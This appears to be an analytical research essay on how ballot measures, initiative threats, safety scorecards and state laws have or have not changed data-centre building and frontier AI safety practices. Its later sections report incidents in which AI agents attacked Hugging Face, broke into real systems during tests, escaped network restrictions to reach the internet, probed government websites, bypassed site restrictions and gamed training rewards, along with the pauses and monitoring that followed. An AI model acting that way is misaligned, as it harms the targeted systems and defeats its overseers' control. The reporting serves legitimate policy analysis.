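In an initiative, residents write a rule and collect enough signatures to put it to a vote. A referendum lets them overturn something the council has already done, such as rezoning farmland, and a recall lets them remove an official before the end of a term. Governing bodies can also put a question to voters. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens started more than half of the November measures, so civil society can't take credit for all of them. In Boulder City, Nevada, for example, officials asked voters to allow data centres in a nearby valley, and voters refused.

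A local initiative can reach the ballot with a few hundred signatures. In Trenton, Ohio, a city with 8,197 registered voters, a petition to ban data centres had 336 valid signatures. The council refused to put the proposal on the ballot, but the Ohio Supreme Court ordered it to (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*). The residents didn't have to show that they had lost money, as a nonprofit suing under California's Unfair Competition Law must, or persuade an attorney general to act for them.

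Officials have several ways to keep a question off the ballot. The village council in Ashville, Ohio, declared an emergency when it approved a deal with the developer EdgeConneX, and argued that this ruled out a referendum. The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument, as WYSU reported in *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026). But in Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. The record of 40 wins in 41 votes leaves out campaigns like the last two, which never got a vote.

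### What the votes require

The measures differ greatly in legal force:

| Kind of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction | Effect if restriction wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory question | 10 | 81% | No legal duty |
| Decision on a particular project | 6 | 79% | Blocks a rezoning or an agreement |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% | Binding |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% | Binding for a limited time |

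The numbers and averages come from Lundry. The remaining 20 measures include bans on data centres above a certain size and rules that add a step before approval. In Janesville, Wisconsin, for instance, voters must now approve any development worth more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. The village of Perry, Ohio, will require data centres that receive tax breaks to provide a financial guarantee.

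The strictest bans are in city charters, which a council generally can't change without another public vote. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its charter. AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) lists eight Ohio communities that adopted charter bans, each with at least 60 percent of the vote. These bans are grade 3 and clearly result from the votes. They are much harder to withdraw than Google's pledge on weapons was, though a state legislature may be able to override them.

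A charter ban applies only inside the city or village limits. Granville, Ohio, passed its ban with 82 percent of the vote, the widest margin of the eight, but no company had proposed a data centre there and organisers called the measure largely symbolic. The ten advisory votes are grade 0 unless officials act on them.

Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where restriction lost. About 75 percent of its 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The result is weak evidence that they wanted a data centre, because the question didn't mention one. Across the country, the vote for restriction averaged 76 percent when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 percent when it didn't.

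Most local restrictions in Ohio did not need a public vote. The state already had 125 local data center moratoriums before the election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). A ballot measure is most useful where the council supports a project that residents oppose.

### Which projects have stopped?

The clearest cancellation is in Oregon, Ohio, a city near Toledo, where nearly 61 percent voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. Within two days, Vantage Data Centers announced that because of the result, its proposal would "not move forward as proposed". The cancellation is grade 2 and strongly attributable to the vote, although "as proposed" leaves room for a smaller or redesigned project.

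The results for other projects are less certain:

| Project | What voters did | What is known about the project |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion data centre, Wilmington, Ohio | Overturned four rezonings | Deal reportedly collapsed before the vote |
| EdgeConneX, Ashville, Ohio | Rejected the village's agreement | Future unclear |
| Meta, Piqua, Ohio | Banned data centres and recalled three officials | City had already signed agreements |
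| Amazon, Trenton, Ohio (18 buildings) | Banned data centres | Site is outside the city limits |
| Viridian Partners, Janesville, Wisconsin | Required a public vote on large projects | Needs voters' approval if it goes ahead |

In Wilmington, the campaign may have helped end the deal before anyone voted. The council rezoned about 546 acres in February 2026, and residents filed their petition in March. A referendum petition normally suspends a new ordinance until the vote, so the developer faced months of uncertainty, and the deal reportedly failed that summer. Without the developer's own explanation, we can have at most moderate confidence that the petition was the cause.

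Piqua voters recalled the mayor, the vice-mayor and another city commissioner for approving Meta's data centre in November 2025 (The Highland County Press, *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*). Disputes over data centres had previously led to recalls and resignations in Prince William County, Virginia (Fortune, 2025). But removing officials doesn't cancel the contracts they approved. Piqua had already signed development and utility agreements for Meta's project, and it is unclear whether the new ban applies. The recall's effect on Meta is grade 0 so far.

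Earlier votes also tended to affect future projects more than current ones. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require the city to get their approval before creating tax districts worth more than $10 million. Such districts can help finance data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the measure as a restriction on future data centres. Vantage had already planned a campus in the city, which President Trump supports.

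#### How much capacity is at stake?

Companies measure a data centre's size by the electricity it can use. Vantage's cancelled project must have been larger than 25 megawatts for the Oregon ban to affect it. Meta's Piqua site could use up to 1,400 megawatts, and Ballotpedia puts the Janesville proposal at 800. If neither were built, the companies would lose up to 2,200 megawatts of planned capacity.

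The largest projects are much bigger than those in Piqua and Janesville. Meta's Louisiana campus is due to reach 5,000 megawatts (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*), and two sites under construction in Texas are planned to have 6,400 and 1,820 megawatts. The Piqua and Janesville projects together would have about a sixth of the capacity planned at those three sites, and neither of the two has been cancelled.

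### Why people voted against data centres

Opposition to data centres extended well beyond the towns with a measure on the ballot. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The 56 percent figure doesn't show how many voters were worried about AI itself, because someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of losing control of AI could give the same answer.

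ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 77 percent of registered voters were concerned about data centers raising electricity bills, and the same share were concerned about deals made without public input and about taxpayer subsidies. Heavy water use worried 74 percent and noise 73 percent. Voters also mention the amount of land data centers occupy (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and two Ohio townships voted on zoning limits meant to protect farmland.

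That July survey can't show whether AI safety mattered, because respondents couldn't choose it as a concern. Gallup's open-ended question in April is a better test. About half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*. Lundry, who reviewed three Election Day surveys and 145 polls, concluded that the election was about affordability, not AI. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people at the door almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

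There is little evidence that concern about AI safety decided the local votes, though Stanciuc mentions earlier polls in which Ohio and Iowa voters put safety ahead of winning the AI race. That matters for anyone hoping to turn the votes into a campaign for safer AI, because a company may be able to satisfy many opponents without changing how it trains or tests a model. In a Rainey Center poll, support for data centres rose by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern ones recycle their water.

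### Could fewer data centres slow frontier AI?

Frontier developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train models, so a shortage of data centres could delay more capable ones. Suppose a developer expects to have 5,000 megawatts next year but loses a site with 1,000, leaving it 20 percent short. If its computing power would otherwise triple every year, the loss sets it back by

ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln(3) = about 0.2 years,

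or roughly two and a half months. Losing several sites at once, or being unable to replace them, would cause a longer delay.

But developers can limit that delay by building somewhere else, and towns that want jobs and tax revenue may welcome them. *Meta is behind Mason County data center project* (Tate, 2026) reports that a Kentucky county approved three agreements for a new Meta campus in October, less than three weeks before the Piqua vote. This shows that Meta had other places to build, though nothing suggests that the Kentucky site replaces Piqua. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) found that the largest technology companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects despite state restrictions. Five of them expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centres in 2026, according to PBS News.

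A developer that runs short of computing power can also choose what to cut. It might limit free users' access to a chatbot to keep its next training project on schedule, or it might reduce safety testing. Local bans could therefore inconvenience customers without slowing training, and even if they did slow it, the resulting model might be no safer.

Statewide restrictions would be harder to avoid than local ones. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. Candidates who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on the same day as the local votes (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air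 and property rights. The current governor, Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data-centre permits.

The 6,400-megawatt site in Texas is meant mostly for Anthropic. If a moratorium stopped it, a frontier developer would lose nearly three times the capacity planned in Piqua and Janesville combined. That would be a more serious constraint than any local vote has produced, and it could affect training directly, as could a court order against xAI's gas turbines in Southaven.

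The November ballot measures did not cause these developments in Texas, because Abbott acted six weeks before the election and Hinojosa won on the same night. Earlier local campaigns may have helped persuade politicians that opposing data centres was popular, but rising electricity bills may have done so too.

If more states adopt restrictions, companies may build abroad. The Rainey Center found that 48 percent of voters would put local concerns about electricity and water first even if that happened, while 28 percent preferred to make building in the United States easier. A local campaign succeeds when a project leaves town, but blocking the project slows AI development only if the company can't build it somewhere else.

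The local votes have probably not slowed frontier training noticeably. The capacity they have clearly stopped is small, and their effect on frontier safety practices is grade 0.

### An initiative as a bargaining threat

Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, has proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. It missed the 2026 ballot with about 70,000 of the 413,487 signatures it needed. It now says it has 130,000, but no official has checked that count. Ohio bases the requirement on the number of people who voted in the last election for governor, so the record turnout in November will raise the number of signatures the group needs (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers in Ohio*).

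The group is already using the prospect of a vote to pressure lawmakers. After the November results, it asked supporters to push them for a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year. A legislature that expects voters to pass a permanent ban might prefer to write a temporary one itself. So far the demand is grade 0.

In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's data-centre ordinance was too weak submitted 700 signatures for a referendum, and in March 2026 the council repealed the ordinance instead of holding the vote. The mayor said that waiting would have left the ordinance suspended for five months, while repealing it let the council write a new one immediately. The repeal is grade 2 and strongly attributable to the petition, but it didn't guarantee stricter rules.

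The same pressure can work on companies. As with a lawsuit, a company has reason to accept a compromise if it expects to lose more by fighting. The sponsor may also prefer a deal to the risk of getting nothing.

California's rules make such deals easier. Sponsors can withdraw an initiative until shortly before it officially qualifies for the ballot, so they can offer to drop it in exchange for a law. Companies often prefer the law because the legislature can amend it later. The legislature generally can't amend a measure that voters have passed unless the measure allows it or voters approve the change.

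In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart collected more than 600,000 signatures for a California privacy initiative that technology companies opposed. Legislators quickly passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, now the state's main privacy law, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative. The law is grade 3, with strong attribution to the threat of a vote.

#### The children's AI measures

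Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, tried a similar approach with AI. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, the law on companion chatbots, but vetoed a stricter bill that Common Sense had sponsored. The group then filed an initiative on children's use of AI. Its sponsors would need 546,651 valid signatures to put a new statute on the ballot, which at $10 each would cost about $5.5 million, not counting advertising.

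OpenAI filed its own children's safety initiative in December. A rival measure can be a strong defence in California, because if voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails. A company can therefore offer a milder version and hope it gets more votes. But competing campaigns are expensive, and OpenAI would have had to run one against a children's charity while families were suing it over teenagers' deaths.

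On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a joint measure covering protections such as age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. OpenAI promised to support it with $10 million. The sponsors later turned to the legislature, and the joint measure doesn't appear to have reached the November ballot.

OpenAI's support for the joint measure is grade 1, and the attribution to Common Sense's initiative is strong. OpenAI had other reasons to want a clear state law, including the lawsuits, but a filing, a rival filing and a merger within three months are hard to explain without the threat of a vote. By agreeing to a deal, Common Sense gained a wealthy ally but gave up the chance that voters would approve stronger rules than OpenAI would accept. The joint measure covered how chatbots treat children but not the containment of dangerous models or delays to their release.

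#### OpenAI's restructuring

Other Californians proposed initiatives aimed at OpenAI's restructuring. One would have created a state body that could review, and potentially reverse, a research charity's conversion into a business. That body might have reopened the deal that the attorneys general accepted in October 2025. The proposals didn't reach the November 2026 ballot and are grade 0.

They were also weak threats. Anyone can file an initiative in California for $2,000, so a filing alone gives a company little reason to negotiate. Common Sense Media had donors, a well-known name and a bill that had already passed the legislature, which made it believable that the group could get its question to voters.

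## What has changed frontier safety practices so far?

The threat of a ballot measure helped persuade OpenAI to back rules on children's chatbots, but it didn't affect how the company contains or releases its most capable models. Developers did change those practices in 2025 and 2026, but the immediate cause of each change was usually something a model had done.

| Made public in 2026 | What happened | What the developer did |
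|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | Stopped some research work, then paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 30 July | Claude models broke into real computer systems during an outside partner's tests | Paused hacking tests and some training |
| Late September | An OpenAI model reached the internet during training, and other agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites | Paused training of its most capable models |
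| 9 October | Claude submitted real forms and got around restrictions on websites | Cut off live internet access in internal tests |

A company can respond to an incident by quietly fixing the fault and carrying on, so the incident alone doesn't explain everything the company does next. Laws, competitors, employees and outside groups may all influence how openly and cautiously it responds.

### Safety frameworks and model reports

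The idea of a safety framework came partly from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals. In 2023 it proposed that developers decide in advance which dangerous capabilities would make them stop until they had better protections. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. That credit is strong evidence that METR influenced the policy, though it did so by offering expertise rather than making a threat.

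Governments then helped spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. By late 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had one.

By 2026 developers were also writing these documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of a covered model from SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The laws are the obvious cause of such documents, so civil society deserves credit for them to the extent that it helped pass those laws.

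The laws require a framework but let the company decide most of what it promises. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Telling the public about incidents

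OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack secret, because Hugging Face had discovered it and gone to the police. Anthropic had more choice about disclosing its own incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to investigate its own tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and eventually found four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

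Anthropic judged that its models had behaved badly within a narrow scope. By its account, the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence of their actions. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it also planned an independent review by METR.

The best explanation for Anthropic's disclosure is therefore that a competitor had already made one. SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to disclose, since California considered even the Hugging Face attack below the law's reporting threshold. EU law requires companies to report serious incidents to the Commission, but not to the public.

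Outside testers also reported incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. In September Transluce, a nonprofit research group, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt but had disclosed a review of other actions by its agents on federal websites. It is unclear whether Transluce's work prompted that disclosure.

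Both companies have since made such reports more routine. OpenAI introduced a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing incidents in September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) was part of an effort to publish more often about how its models behave. The reports are grade 1. There is strong evidence that the incidents and a competitor's example caused them, but only weak evidence that civil society did.

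### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had slowed its work twice before the September pause. After the Hugging Face attack, it immediately stopped research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Later, for two weeks, it suspended reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

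As well as the attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also began monitoring its models much more closely, and estimated that this would take about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Monitoring a test that needs $10 million of computing would therefore cost about $2 million. That expense makes the change, which is grade 2, more than a public relations exercise.

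Nonprofits may deserve some indirect credit. The test result mattered partly because OpenAI's framework already included a threshold, an idea METR had helped develop. But the attack alone would have given OpenAI reason to slow down.

#### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, because its safety case had assumed that a model couldn't get online (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). Training resumed on 1 October with the models working offline, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

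OpenAI stopped the first run because of the breach, but the wider pause has more possible causes. Condon reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites, while lawmakers and technology experts were pressing developers to slow down. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects this to the security incidents, resignations, and viral warnings by former researchers.

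OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A training pause could have freed some capacity for customers, but there is no evidence that this was a motive.

OpenAI's own explanation for the pause is the most convincing. The company identified a specific fault, paused the work exposed to it, and resumed after changing the system. Public pressure may have made managers more cautious, but no outside group can show that its demand caused the pause. The federal government didn't order the pause, and President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

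#### Slower releases and new reviews

On 28 September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the danger of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day, which gave the company another reason to look careful.

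OpenAI's researchers clearly influenced this decision, but they did so as part of their job. Nothing suggests that they had to organise or threaten to leave, as Google's employees did over Project Maven.

The government had already slowed another release. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time, because of security concerns (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

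On the day of the Astra delay, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", since nobody yet knows how to make such an argument as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries.

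By November OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These controls are grade 2, with strong attribution to the summer and autumn incidents. The attorneys general's terms had protected the safety committee's power to halt releases, but no public evidence shows that the committee demanded the new controls.

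### Anthropic's tests without the internet

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic suggested it didn't need one. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own hacking tests, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

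In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for all internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified them and briefed the White House, but considered the incidents much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in the summer.

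The company therefore took a broader precaution after a milder problem. It may have lost patience with fixing one test at a time. OpenAI had moved its frontier training offline eight days earlier, which made the step easier to justify. Incidents on government websites were also bound to attract officials' attention. The suspension is grade 2, and there is no public evidence that civil society caused it.

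Some of Anthropic's earlier changes did not follow a public incident. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. These details come from the company, which has reason to present itself as careful, though it also admits that reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to act, because a model that learns to cheat is less useful to customers.

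### Why executives asked for a slowdown

In September, after the Hugging Face attack and a surge in AI-driven research, Amodei called for a slowdown. He set out three steps towards it: outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments worldwide.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI could improve itself and give safety work time to catch up. Under one proposal, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

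A less flattering explanation is that slower progress would suit Anthropic, since a rule that slowed every developer could help it keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was ahead of its competitors, had become profitable and was preparing to go public. But this doesn't explain why Amodei invited evaluators into Anthropic before requiring the same of competitors.

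The Hugging Face attack is also an incomplete explanation, because Amodei had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that transparency laws were not enough. The attack probably strengthened a view he was already forming.

Campaigners had been asking for a pause since the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for one in 2023. Amodei mentions that idea only to say it "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Campaigners may have made the idea familiar, but there is no good evidence that they, or the employees behind the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, changed his mind.

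METR has a better claim to have changed safety practices. When Amodei described the agents in the Hugging Face attack as a "fanatically devoted collective", he linked to METR's investigation. He also named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted companies to let in, with access like an employee's. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This change is grade 2, and can be moderately attributed to METR's expertise. In Baron's terms, METR is a cooperative group, and hostile campaigners may have made its help more attractive.

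Amodei also writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. If so, job applicants can influence safety without organising. But he gives no example that outsiders can check, and he is crediting his own company with improving its competitors.

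Dario Amodei's proposals have had little success outside Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception there. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports pacing through joint action by developers and governments, but leaves the details for later. The legislative proposals are grade 1 for now.

### Do scorecards hold companies to their promises?

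The Future of Life Institute tries to make AI companies compete on safety by grading them. For each edition of its AI Safety Index, it collects public documents and survey answers from the companies, and reviewers grade the companies on this evidence. The July 2026 edition used 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Grades follow the US grade-point scale, on which 4.0 is an A.

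Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives these results for the largest US developers:

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |

The top three companies were weakest in existential safety, which covers a company's plans for preventing the most extreme harms, such as losing control of AI far more capable than people. Meta and xAI had already received some of the lowest possible grades in this area in the December edition, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025).

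Small changes in the letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score was 0.02 points short of a C+. The index also can't show how safe a particular model is. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores combine technical work with governance and transparency, and don't certify how models perform in use. A company could therefore raise its grade by publishing a document it already had.

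The Future of Life Institute's grades have risen since the first edition in 2024. *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes an article that recorded a C for Anthropic and a D+ or lower for the other five companies. Meta failed that year. However, the institute has since changed its indicators, and new laws have forced companies to publish more. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the first edition's purpose was "not to shame anybody". He may have hoped that competition would improve the companies' behaviour, but there is little evidence that it has. Four leading developers weakened their promises to pause while the institute was grading them.

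OpenAI paused some of its work within weeks of that finding. A company that has dropped its promise to pause may still pause when a model frightens its managers. That is some comfort, but a binding promise would matter most when managers aren't frightened and a competitor is about to release a new model.

#### Tracking individual promises

The Midas Project, which also accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, checks whether companies keep specific promises. Its Seoul Tracker compares developers' conduct with what they pledged at the 2024 summit, and its Watchtower project records changes to their safety policies.

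In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would finish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI published the revised framework in August (grade 1).

The tracker made xAI's missed deadline public, but the evidence that it led xAI to produce its framework is weak. xAI took another three months, and by then it had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework. A tracker probably works best when someone with more power, such as a regulator or a journalist, can use it to ask about a specific broken promise.

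### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google gave campaigners an opening in 2025 when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the outside organisations that tested each model.

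Google told Time that it was keeping its commitments. It said Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by the UK AI Security Institute. Earlier, it had explained the missing model card by calling the March version "experimental".

The companies had promised in Seoul to report publicly on their models but had not agreed on a deadline, so Google could publish late and deny that it had broken its promise. The parliamentarians still had a good argument that publishing late undermined the promise's purpose, since a safety report is of limited use to people who have already been using the model for a month.

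Google's reply is grade 1. The letter didn't produce the Gemini report, which had appeared four months earlier. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model that November, but it had already done the same for another version of Gemini 2.5 on 1 August, before the letter. The EU's new duties, which took effect on 2 August, are at least as plausible a cause as the letter.

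California's SB 53 has largely settled when a large developer must publish its report on a new model. Since January 2026, the report has been due by the time the developer makes the model available for others to use, which probably includes releasing a public "experimental" version. The state can seek a penalty if the report is late, a power the parliamentarians did not have.

### How California and New York passed their laws

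Nonprofits helped pass SB 53 after failing to get a stronger bill signed. In 2024 Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047. It would have required developers to obtain outside audits and to be able to shut down their models, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Major developers opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

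Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025, they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Senator Scott Wiener added much of this to his new bill, SB 53, the next month. It initially required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in early September, and Newsom signed it at the end of the month.

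After the veto, the sponsors kept the issue before the legislature and found a version the governor would accept. The experts' report and Anthropic's support made it easier for him to sign. There is moderate evidence that nonprofits caused the law to pass, but they had less influence over how strict it was.

Encode and other nonprofits supported New York's RAISE Act, which passed the legislature in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier draft had also required annual outside audits.

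Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken or veto the bill, while more than 150 parents asked her to sign it unchanged. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. They dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

The supporters kept some provisions stronger than California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee them. These duties will be grade 3 once they take effect in January 2027. Nonprofits and parents probably helped the law survive, but they lost the provision that would have affected releases most directly.

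Outside audits, which legislators cut from both states' bills, are now among the requirements Amodei wants Congress to impose.
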